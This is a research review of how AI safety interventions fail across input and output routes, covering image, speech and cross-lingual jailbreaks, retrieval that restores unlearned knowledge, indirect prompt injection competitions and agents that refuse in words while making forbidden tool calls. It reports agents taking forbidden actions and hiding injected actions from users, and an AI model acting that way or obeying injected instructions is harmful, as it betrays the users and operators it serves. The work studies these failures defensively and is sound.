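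The study compared seven methods for erasing concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten objects and three art styles. It ran several tests on each method. One test used learned embeddings. In another, the original generator ran the first 10 of 50 steps and the generator with the concept erased finished the picture. A third kept the ordinary prompt but added extra random noise at every step. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column shows how often it recognised concepts that the generator should have kept.

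| Method | Ordinary prompt | Learned embedding | Finishing a picture | Extra noise | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD, whole denoiser | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
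| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

UCE and both versions of ESD appeared to have only misdirected the generator. Gradient ascent came closest to removing the concept, but also damaged other concepts the most.

The extra-noise probe is the most informative about surviving knowledge because it keeps the prompt the same and gives the generator no example of the concept, whereas unfinished pictures and learned embeddings add outside information. Lu and colleagues ran the probe several times for each prompt and kept the image that best matched the concept. Selecting images this way raises the rate, but it cannot produce a church if none of the images contained one. The rates of 22% to 31% for UCE and ESD are therefore good evidence that a route to the concept remains.

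Another test examined what the generators drew in place of the erased concept. As gradient ascent and task vectors grew stronger, the images tended to settle on one replacement. ESD produced more varied images, as if the generator had received no prompt. This fits the proposed distinction, but Lu and colleagues say the distinction isn't absolute. STEREO, for example, resisted optimised inputs well, but the concept returned much more often when the STEREO-edited generator finished a picture that the original generator had begun. In the published version, they recommend testing erasure with more than adversarial text.

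### How a language model reads a picture

Many chat models that accept images consist of a language model with two extra parts, as Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, explain. An image encoder $V$ turns the picture $x_I$ into vectors. A projector $P$ converts them into vectors that the language model $L$ can read alongside the text vectors $e_T$. The answer is then

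$$y = L\big(e_T,\ P(V(x_I))\big).$$

Everything passes through the language model, so the model as a whole is a cut, which gives some reason to hope that safety training on text will also cover images. But the projector can produce vectors unlike those of any word, and training on text alone contains no examples of how to treat them. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier account of this problem as "mismatched generalization", in which safety training fails to extend to everything a model can do.

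A gap between text and images could have at least three causes, each of which suggests a different test.

| Explanation | Why the safeguard fails | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Separate route | The content reaches the output through parts that the intervention did not change | Change those parts and see whether the gap closes |
| Missing training | Both channels use the same parts, but the training examples covered only one channel | Add varied examples from the other channel |
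| Unfamiliar input | The form of the input disturbs the safeguard, whatever the input contains | Add an input of that form with no content |

More than one can be true of the same model, and a higher attack success rate for images fits all three.

### Harmful requests as text, pictures and speech

Early multimodal attacks showed that images could get around refusal training. Balaji and colleagues credit the first demonstration to a 2023 study that paired altered images with harmless text. A later attack, FigStep, wrote the harmful request inside a picture, where the image encoder could read it. These attacks worked well on early open models. Chakraborty and colleagues found that a version of LLaVA gave unsafe answers to about 16% of harmful text requests but to 76% of attacks using composed images. The two sets contained different requests, so the gap can't be attributed to the input channel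 alone.

Newer studies include text versions of the same requests, with mixed results. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) moved whole harmful instructions from text into images. This raised the attack success rate by an average of 11.6 percentage points across three open models. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) kept the request in text and added a picture that was harmless by itself. Across eight models, attacks succeeded 31% of the time with the picture and 35% without it.

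| Model | With picture | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 30% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 47% | 31% |

In the first study, the model has to read the harmful request from the image. The second study keeps the request in text, where text-based safety training can act on it, and only adds a picture alongside.

Speech doesn't have a consistent effect either. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) reports that attacks on OpenAI models succeeded about ten points more often as audio than as text, while Qwen2.5-Omni was more vulnerable to text. In *The Alignment Curse* (2026), five multimodal models refused most plain harmful requests in both audio and text, and text attacks had the highest average success rate. Models also differ in which type of input most easily misleads them on ordinary questions. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks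 on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) put the same misleading cue in a text prompt, in speech or in writing within a video. On one benchmark, the text prompt worked best on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the writing in the video worked best on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

### The effect of a blank picture

*The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested the unfamiliar-input explanation by attaching the same blank image to every request and leaving the text unchanged. The table shows how often four hosted models refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, and how often they complied with harmful ones.

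| Model | Harmless requests refused, text only | With blank image | Harmful requests answered, text only | With blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 63% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12% | 46% | 6% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% | 34% | 11% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% | 13% | 14% | 13% |

The blank image made three of the four models more cautious. It hardly affected their answers to neutral requests, except in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose refusal rate on these rose from 1% to 14%. The image had the opposite effect on two open models. Pixtral 12B answered 48% of harmful requests without the image and 81% with it, and the other model's rate rose by 39 percentage points.

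A blank image contains no information about the request, so these changes can't be explained by harmful content taking a separate route. Longer input doesn't explain them either. In one open Qwen model, the largest blank image raised refusals of harmless requests from 54% to 86%, while filler text of similar length left the rate at 54%.

The cause may be the attachment itself rather than its unfamiliarity. Zhang and colleagues conclude that some models use the attachment as a shortcut when deciding whether to refuse, though they don't claim to know how the models acquired it. They point out that a model could reasonably treat an attachment as a sign of risk, since users may attach images more often to sensitive requests, but a sensible rule would not depend on the colour of a blank image. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 22 points more often when the image was black than when it was white. Gemini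 2.5 Flash refused more often when the system prompt referred to "any file attached", even though nobody had attached a file.

This result complicates comparisons between text and image attacks, including the 11.6-point rise in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*. Moving a request into an image changes where the content appears and also adds an image to the input. A third condition, with the request as text beside a blank image, would help separate these effects. If the presence of an image makes a model more cautious, the usual comparison could hide a weakness in how the model handles requests written in images.

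Some studies have examined how images affect a model's internal activations. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) found that adding an image moves activations partly towards those for safe requests, so the model may treat a harmful request as harmless. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) found that, in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the refusal direction was most active for harmful text and less active for harmful images.

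These measurements are consistent with a weaker refusal signal for images, but they don't show what weakens it. A picture of a dangerous object may also express a harmful intention less clearly than a sentence. To test whether such a shift causes the failures, researchers can reverse it and see whether refusals return. They also need to try random changes of the same size, because any large change can disrupt a model. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies this control across four model families.

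### Unlearning with text and testing with images

If both channels depend on the same parts of the language model, training on text alone might protect both. Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on two versions of LLaVA, changing only the language model's weights. They combined unlearning with refusal training, which made harmful answers less likely and refusals more likely while keeping answers to ordinary requests close to the originals.

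The text-only training greatly reduced unsafe answers to image attacks. In LLaVA 1.5, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 76% to 8% on the composed-image attacks and from 38% to 2% on a second set of image attacks. In LLaVA 1.6, the rates fell from 55% to 2% and from 41% to 2%. Unlearning with harmful images worked less well in LLaVA 1.5, leaving rates of 28% and 21%.

The image examples in that last comparison all came from FigStep and may have been too narrow, so the comparison doesn't show that text is a better training channel. When Chakraborty and colleagues instead taught the model to refuse, FigStep examples left the rate on composed-image attacks at 61%, but a more varied set of image attacks lowered it to 8%. This supports the missing-training explanation, since examples from the new channel can close much of the gap if they are varied enough.

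Balaji and colleagues tested unlearning in both directions on three models that connect images to the language model in different ways. LLaVA uses a simple projector, InstructBLIP compresses each picture into 32 vectors, and IDEFICS adds layers throughout the language model that take input from the picture. The table shows the share of answers that the safety classifier Llama Guard rated unsafe.

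| Model | Text requests, before unlearning | Text requests, after unlearning with images | FigStep images, after unlearning with text | Varied text images, after unlearning with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 36.1% | 13.9% | under 0.5% | 16.3% |
| InstructBLIP | 15.3% | 2.8% | under 0.5% | 19.2% |
| IDEFICS | 31.9% | 9.7% | under 0.5% | 39.4% |

Unlearning with text again protected the models against FigStep images. Unlearning with images protected less well against text, except in InstructBLIP. Retraining only the image encoder, or only the connection to the language model, gave no protection against text requests. A text request never passes through the image encoder, so this is a clear case of a separate route.

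The last column comes from 90 new images of harmful requests, written in 11 styles that included role-play and several languages. Balaji and colleagues conclude that changing the channel recovers most of the unlearned behaviour. But FigStep images also contain harmful requests as written text, and the same models resisted them almost completely, so the image channel alone can't explain the difference. The new styles may be harder to refuse in any form. The researchers could check this by sending the same 90 requests as plain text.

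The claim that most of the behaviour returned also depends on the measure. Between 58% and 69% of the replies to these images contained no standard refusal phrase, but many such replies can be nonsense, so this measure can overcount unsafe answers. Llama Guard undercounts them. When people checked a sample of answers, it had missed about half of the unsafe ones, and 74% of the unsafe ones from models that had undergone unlearning. The true rate probably lies between the two measures.

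The unlearning appears to have been shallow. In LLaVA, unlearning with text reduced the success rate of image attacks from 86% to 1% but hardly changed the model's internal representations of the harmful images. Balaji and colleagues think the training mainly altered a late decision shared by the text and image channels. Such a change can affect several channels at once but may leave the underlying knowledge intact.

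The paper's own method, CrossInf, applies unlearning only to the parts of the language model that most influence the other channel. On the 90 images, it reduced the share of answers that Llama Guard rated unsafe to zero in all three models. But 47% of LLaVA's answers still contained no refusal phrase, so people would need to read the answers to confirm the improvement.

### Text edits and generated pictures

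The output channel can matter as much as the input channel. Some newer models write text and generate images, using a shared language model to guide the image generator. In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed facts in three such models by editing the language model's weights. For example, they edited a model to say that apples are blue, then asked for a picture of an apple without mentioning a colour. Their benchmark, UNIKE, covers 2,971 edited subjects.

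The edits rarely carried over to pictures. BLIP3o had the best overall success rate in pictures, 18.5%, but gave the new answer in text 76.3% of the time. The highest success rate in text, about 92%, came from a different model and set of facts, where 13% of the pictures showed the new fact.

The channel accounts for only part of the gap. For edits to visible properties such as colour, success on text prompts fell by roughly 70% when the prompt placed the object in a scene instead of using the edit's original wording. An edit that depends this much on wording would probably fail on many image prompts even if images and text took the same route through the model.

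Gao and colleagues also measured how much the edit changed the vectors that guide the image generator. In Ovis-U1, the average vector moved by a cosine distance of only 0.018. When the model first generated the edited fact as text and then used that text in the prompt, the distance rose to 0.154, and the share of correct pictures rose from 9.7% to 28.3% with the same editing method. In BLIP3o, this extra step raised the share only from 18.5% to 19.3%.

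An edit can therefore change the next word without changing much of what the image generator receives, which is evidence that the model uses partly separate routes for text and pictures. Asking the unedited models directly for a blue apple would also help, since some failures may come from poor drawing or from errors by the model that judged the pictures. For safety purposes, a correct text answer after an edit is weak evidence of what the same model will draw.

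### Unlearning in one language and asking in another

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, tested how far unlearning spreads across 174 combinations of language and script. They taught models mostly invented facts in one language, made them unlearn some of these in the same language, and then asked about them in the others. They also trained control models that never saw the facts to be forgotten. If $p$ is the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, the access that remains is

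$$R=\frac{p_{\text{unlearned}}-p_{\text{control}}}{p_{\text{taught}}-p_{\text{control}}}.$$

A value of 0 means the result matches the control, and 1 means unlearning had no effect. If the probability was 0.9 before unlearning, 0.5 afterwards and 0.1 in the control, half of the access remains.

| Method | Other languages with at least 90% of access removed | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|
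| Gradient difference | 71% | 26% |
| SimNPO, which lowers the probability of the unwanted answers | 30% | 49% |
| RMU | 18% | 75% |

The effect of gradient difference spread furthest, but when the question and answer were both in another language, it lowered the correct answer's probability below the control's on average. This suggests that it damaged the model's answers more generally rather than removing only the facts.

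The models had learned these facts in only one language and must have drawn on that learning to answer questions in others, so they probably did not store a separate copy of each fact in every language. The unlearning seems to have blocked some ways of reaching the knowledge and left others open, as expected under the missing-training explanation. Changing only the script of a question can be enough to recover the answer. In one example, unlearning with Hindi questions in the Latin alphabet reduced the probability of the correct answer from 0.538 to below 0.001, but for the same question in the usual Hindi script, the probability fell only from 0.984 to 0.955.

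Other studies also find that unlearning spreads unevenly across languages. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that it often carries over between closely related languages but can weaken considerably across scripts. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) finds that it spreads more between languages that share more of the model's internal representations (correlation 0.50). The spread also depends on which language the unlearning is done in. With one method in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), unlearning in Bengali left an access score of 0.519 in English, while unlearning in English left only 0.009 in Bengali.

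Unlearning in every language would cover more routes, but Skow and colleagues found that it also did more damage to knowledge the model should keep. They therefore looked for small sets of languages from which unlearning would carry over to the rest. In tests with six languages, they unlearned facts in three and measured access to those facts in the other three. Even the best choice of three left between 20% and 46% of the original access, depending on the model and the set of languages.

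## Retrieved documents and tool outputs

A retrieved document or tool output usually adds information to a question, whereas translating the question adds little. A document can therefore resupply knowledge that a developer has removed from the weights. Documents and tools can also change a model's behaviour without supplying anything it lacked, for example by making it less likely to refuse.

### The cat, the tiger and the zebra

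Shumailov and colleagues build their tiger example from six basic properties, which they call axioms: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. A model combines these into concepts, called theorems. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and a big striped animal that gallops is a zebra.

After perfect unlearning of "tiger", a user can restore the concept by defining it from these properties. Removing "striped" as well would prevent this, but the model could then no longer recognise a zebra. Write $M$ for the original model, $\hat M$ for the unlearned one, $\hat X$ for questions about the removed knowledge and $p$ for the text the user adds. The claim is that for some $p$,

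$$\hat M(p+\hat X)\approx M(\hat X).$$

Shumailov and colleagues argue for this claim but do not test it experimentally. In the tiger example, the user has to supply exactly what the developer removed, so someone who doesn't know what a tiger is gains nothing. In their second example, the developer removes every use of the word "bomb" from the training data, but a user describes the object without naming it, and the model works out an answer from the chemistry it retained. This user supplies a description that almost anyone could write and gets back a method they did not have.

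The argument is therefore strongest when a short, familiar description lets the model use a lot of knowledge it still has, and weakest when the user wants the removed knowledge itself. For example, if a model has lost the year the World Health Organization was founded, a user can restore it only by typing the year.

Users who lack the missing piece could search for it by trial and error. Six properties have only 64 combinations. But if a procedure required the right ten out of 1,000 known elements, there would be about $2.6\times10^{23}$ combinations, and the user would need a way to recognise the right one. Unlearning a long and obscure procedure may therefore give real protection even if the model still knows all the elements, unless it can infer the right combination. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to predict what a model can infer from harmless facts.

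A search tool removes much of this work, because the user only needs to know what to ask for. If a public page contains the whole procedure, however, the user could have read it without the model. The model then helps only by finding, explaining and adapting the text. To measure that help, researchers could compare people who have only the documents with people who also have the unlearned model.

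### Can an unlearned model use what it reads?

*Forget to Know, Remember to Use* tested six unlearning methods on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, both fine-tuned on facts about invented authors. After unlearning, the models answered questions about the removed facts with and without the answer in the prompt. RMU, gradient ascent and gradient difference lowered Gemma's score almost to zero even when the prompt contained the answer. After RMU, Gemma responded to one such question by repeating a nonsense syllable. UNDIAL, the method that best preserved the ability to use the prompt, was less effective than RMU at removing the facts.

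These failures show that some unlearning methods damage a model's ability to handle a subject as well as its memory of it. They don't refute the argument about perfect unlearning, since a model that had never seen the facts could read about an invented author as easily as about anyone else.

Developers can largely avoid this damage. Adding the training term that rewards correct use of the context raised the average score for three of the methods from 0.54 to 0.98 out of 1 in Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.97 in Qwen. Unaided recall changed by only two or three percentage points. Leaving the damage in place would protect only weakly against misuse if the model could still use a document that described the subject in other words.

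A prompt can recover removed knowledge without supplying it again. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that changing only the prompt, to emphasise words tied to the removed knowledge, recovered about twice as much of that knowledge as sampling answers at random did. Unless the emphasised words gave the answers away, the knowledge was still in the weights, and the prompt reached it through a route that unlearning had left intact.

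### The same questions with and without documents

Retrieval can also weaken refusal in models that have not undergone unlearning. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without the five Wikipedia paragraphs that best matched each question. Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without the paragraphs and 9.2% with them. Seven other models also showed large changes.

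Most of the documents were harmless, and only 5.3% of the sets of five contained a harmful answer to the question. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for some of the models.

| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | Documents with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
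| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

About 82% of Llama 3 8B's unsafe answers with retrieval came after it was given harmless documents. The last two columns cover different questions, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of harmful documents alone. Gemma's low rates are also misleading, because it used documents poorly and refused 22% of ordinary questions in a separate test.

An and colleagues read a sample of the cases in which harmless documents led to unsafe answers. In some, the model repurposed the information, for example by turning a text about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In others, it added harmful details that were already in its weights, although the prompt restricted it to the documents. The model had refused to give those details without retrieval. The prompts with documents also had different instructions from those without, so the documents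 may not explain the entire change.

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl et al., 2025) found a similar decline in five smaller models with access to search tools. On one set of harmful requests, searching Wikipedia lowered the refusal rate from 90% to 62% in a Qwen model and from 82% to 65% in a Llama model. The paper also compared the open models with "uncensored" versions that lacked the refusal direction. Models with search refused less often than their uncensored versions on some tests of social bias, but the uncensored versions always refused least on harmful requests.

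Most of the decline appeared after a single retrieved document, and a more accurate search made little difference. Yu and colleagues conclude that the presence of retrieved text matters more than its content. But this test did not include deliberately irrelevant documents, and adding search also changed the model's instructions.

### Missing facts or a change of subject?

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) did include irrelevant documents. It tested five open models on 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. The models received either no documents, documents that contained the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, or documents on unrelated subjects such as gardening. The table shows how often the models gave the correct answer.

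| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi 4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Including the answer in a document made by far the largest difference. The models probably didn't know much of this information. On a separate set of harmless questions, they answered 4% to 10% correctly without documents and 82% to 92% correctly when a document contained the answer. Much of the increase on the harmful questions is therefore likely to be resupply.

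Unrelated documents led to the fewest harmful answers, so a longer context alone doesn't make these models less safe. Harmful answers fell partly because the models replied that the documents lacked the necessary information. Such replies don't show that a safeguard is working, because the same model may answer when given the right document.

With documents on the same topic, the rate of harmful answers stayed near or below its original level in three models, rose slightly in Phi, and rose clearly only in Qwen. Qwen refused one question when it had no documents. With related documents, it noted that they didn't contain the answer and then gave one anyway.

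These results seem to conflict with An and colleagues' finding that harmless documents often lead to unsafe answers. The questions may explain the difference. Those in *RAG-Safety-Bench* require specific facts, so a model that doesn't refuse still can't answer them if it lacks those facts. An and colleagues also used broader requests, such as one for a misleading speech about climate change, that a model can fulfil from general knowledge.

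Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, tested eight open models with retrieved pages that varied in topic and in whether they supported or opposed the harmful behaviour. They rated the harmfulness of replies from 1 to 5. The average was 1.80 without a page and 1.72 with unrelated pages. It rose to 2.91 with pages that supported the behaviour, and to 2.25 even with pages that opposed it. The prompts for related and unrelated pages had the same form, so the instruction to use a page can't explain the rise.

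The replies often contained harmful details that were not in the opposing page, and hiding the page's subject-specific words made the model refuse again. This suggests that a relevant page can help bring out knowledge the model already has. The effect was much smaller in some closed models. Opposing pages raised the rating by less than 0.1 in GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude model, but by 0.61 in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

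The order of events also mattered. The average rating was 2.66 when a model fetched a page in response to the harmful request itself, and 2.44 when it fetched the same page for a harmless request and then received the harmful one. The extra turn in the conversation accounted for only about a third of this kind of reduction. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a model becomes less likely to refuse once it has begun to act on a request.

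Filtering the documents would miss much of the problem. The safety classifier Llama Guard flagged only 39% of the pages that supported the harmful behaviour and 19% of those that opposed it. When it judged the request and the page together, it blocked 86% of the pairs, but only 35% when a neutral request for a summary replaced the harmful one.

An agent may also retrieve its own notes. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that notes from earlier, harmless tasks sometimes turned a safe response into an unsafe one. The notes focused on how to carry out actions, which could be dangerous in a new setting.

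### Using retrieval to imitate unlearning

Developers can also use retrieved text to suppress a subject. In *When Machine Unlearning Meets Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) added entries to the document collection that a model consults. Each entry combined a description of a subject, such as Harry Potter, with an instruction to keep it confidential. The description helps the search find the entry, and the instruction makes the model decline to answer.

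The test covered 100 topics, with five questions about each. On ChatGPT and Gemini, the method suppressed the answers 99.3% of the time on average. It needs no access to the weights, so it works for someone who uses a model through a company's service. It is also easy to reverse, since deleting the entry restores the subject.

But the weights still hold everything they held before. Wang and colleagues assume that users cannot bypass the retrieval step, which is not true of an open-weight model that anyone can run without retrieval. Even in a hosted service, the method works only if the search detects that a question concerns the suppressed subject. In their main test it always did, but the search used GPT-4o and the questions came from a list of known topics. Less direct questions would better test the search's coverage.

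The method also relies on the model obeying instructions in retrieved text. If a system treated all retrieved text only as data, it would ignore the confidentiality instructions, and its developers would have to put them elsewhere.

### Instructions hidden in documents

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places an instruction in a web page, email or file that a model will read while working for someone else. The instruction makes the model serve the attacker's purpose with abilities and permissions it already has, so it need not contain any knowledge the model lacks. In one test scenario, a marketing email led an assistant to mark an urgent message as read and omit it from its summary.

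A document can give a model both information it lacks and an instruction. Researchers can separate the two effects by testing one version of the document with only the facts and another with only the instruction. Removing knowledge from the model's weights may help when the document supplies only some of the missing facts, but it does little against an instruction to delete a file or forward a message.

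*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models, either through the user's message or through outside content such as retrieved documents and tool outputs. Attempts to extract confidential information succeeded 29.8% of the time through outside content and 7.8% through the user's message. For attempts to elicit prohibited content, the rates were 15.9% and 4.8%. Participants chose their own attacks, so the differences may not be due to the channel alone.

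*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if it produced the harmful action and left no sign of it in the final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

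Even a 0.5% success rate can matter when attempts take little effort, since attackers can repeat them and learn from failures. However, the participants could see the conversation and knew the exact action they had to cause, which are advantages many attackers lack.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Refusal training mostly teaches models what to write, but an agent can also act by calling tools. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools in settings such as finance and education, then asked for things the rules forbade. They recorded whether the model attempted a forbidden call and whether it refused in its final reply.

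With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden tool calls in 80% of tests, and the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. Much of this difference arose because Claude made no tool calls at all in 74% of tests. In tests with at least one call, every model avoided forbidden ones only 11% to 24% of the time. Adding a safety instruction helped all six models, raising GPT-5.2's overall rate from 31% to 73%.

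Some models refused in writing but still made the forbidden tool call. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 did this in 79% of its written refusals and Claude in 7%. However, Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the final reply, after all the calls had ended, so a model may have looked up private records and then declined to reveal them. That is a less serious failure than disclosing them. Software that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted those calls. It did reduce how often they revealed personal data after a forbidden call, by 6 to 31 percentage points with the neutral prompt.

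Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared matched requests in chat and with tools. The last column of the table can be calculated from their other figures.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls on refused requests | Unsafe calls on other harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | about 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | about 41% |
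| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | about 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | about 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | about 14% |

A refusal in chat makes an unsafe tool call less likely but doesn't rule it out. The chat and tool versions of each request had the same purpose, but only the tool version named specific tools, so wording may explain some of the difference in results.

Gupta and colleagues also measured the refusal direction in each of the five models. It was less active in four of them when tools were available, and weaker activity predicted unsafe calls in all five. Restoring it to its chat level prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. A weaker refusal signal therefore explains only part of the problem, and strengthening it can interfere with legitimate work.

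*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), by the same researchers as *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, examines the decision to fetch a page. The researchers gave seven open models harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant page. When a model chose to fetch the page, its answer was harmful 74.5% of the time, averaged across models. This doesn't show that the page caused the harm, because the models may already have been inclined to comply with those requests.

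A model that declined to fetch the page could still give a harmful answer. Mistral 7B declined for 92% of the harmful requests, yet 67% of all its answers were harmful, and it produced most of those from its own weights alone. A test that counted only harmful tool use would have rated it as one of the safest models.

Training models to refuse in plain text also made some of them less likely to fetch pages for harmful requests, without stopping ordinary tool use. Safety training in chat can therefore carry over to actions, but some harmful tool calls remained, so developers have to test the actions directly.

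### Evidence from systems in use

There is much less evidence from deployed assistants. Dziemian and colleagues cite several demonstrations from 2024 and 2025 of indirect prompt injection in working products. These show that the attacks are possible outside a laboratory, but not how often criminals use them. Nobody knows how many attempts fail, and users may not notice a successful attack that leaves no trace in the reply.

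The competition results can't fill this gap because Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not as real-world frequencies. Even that upper bound is uncertain, because the rates average over beginners and experts, and a skilled attacker might do better.

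## Trials of interventions meant to cover every route, and what full coverage requires

Some interventions block more than one route. TEA retrains every text encoder in an image generator, EMBER edits a language model's embeddings along with its later layers, and extended-refusal training produces refusals that mostly persist after the refusal direction is removed. Developers have also tried measures that should cover far more routes, such as keeping a subject out of the training data or checking all of a model's inputs and outputs.

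### Keeping a subject out of the training data

A model can't recall a fact that its training data never contained, though it may infer the fact or read it later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well leaving facts out of the training data protects a model whose weights are public. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and some on data without the biology documents that might help someone make a weapon.

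Their filter had two stages. The first flagged any training document containing at least two technical terms from a list that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. The second used a small classifier to decide whether to remove each flagged document. About 91% of documents were not flagged, so filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of the main training data.

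When O'Brien and colleagues had the models rate each possible answer separately, without seeing the other choices, the filtered models scored no better than chance on the removed subject. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not suffer. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the subject by training them for 10,000 steps on the 24,453 documents. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by circuit breaking, the best earlier method, which trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful text. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models nothing about the removed subject.

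A filtered model has no old pathway to reopen, so an attacker has to supply the knowledge. This takes little computing power, as each attack ran for about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be harder to get, and cite a cost of over $200,000 for the benchmark and datasets they used. Their result may somewhat overstate how well filtering protects a model, because the filter's list of terms came from the same documents they used for the attack. A developer filtering a less well-documented subject might miss more.

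The main route still open is to supply the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each with a scientific abstract that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well on them. Circuit breaking made models fail these questions even when they were given the abstract, so it and filtering complement each other. But no model in the study withstood an attacker who first retrained it and then supplied the abstract.

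O'Brien and colleagues optimised a single change to the activations on 32 questions and tested it on others. It was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions, even in the filtered models, but not when the models rated each answer separately. They suspect that the change taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Always picking the longest answer, for example, scores 46% on the original benchmark. The control suggested earlier for Cui and colleagues' clamped features was to check whether a single change works on new questions. Passing that check would therefore be good evidence of surviving knowledge only if the questions didn't reward guessing.

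O'Brien and colleagues have published both the filtered and unfiltered models, so other researchers can use the filtered ones as controls in unlearning experiments.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but poorly for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. Earlier attempts to filter out toxic text did not reliably make models safer.

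### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Skills may also be difficult to filter out. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed material about cyberattacks from the training of an open-weight model to limit misuse. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

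The version trained with the material therefore improved on K3 by 57.2 percentage points, and removing the material reduced that improvement by 9.5 points, about a sixth. The failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but someone with many targets could still expect to succeed on most of them.

According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot removed security-related text from mid-training, a stage after the main training that uses selected data, and security tasks from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It kept general programming tasks in both. In the test, the model received a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program.

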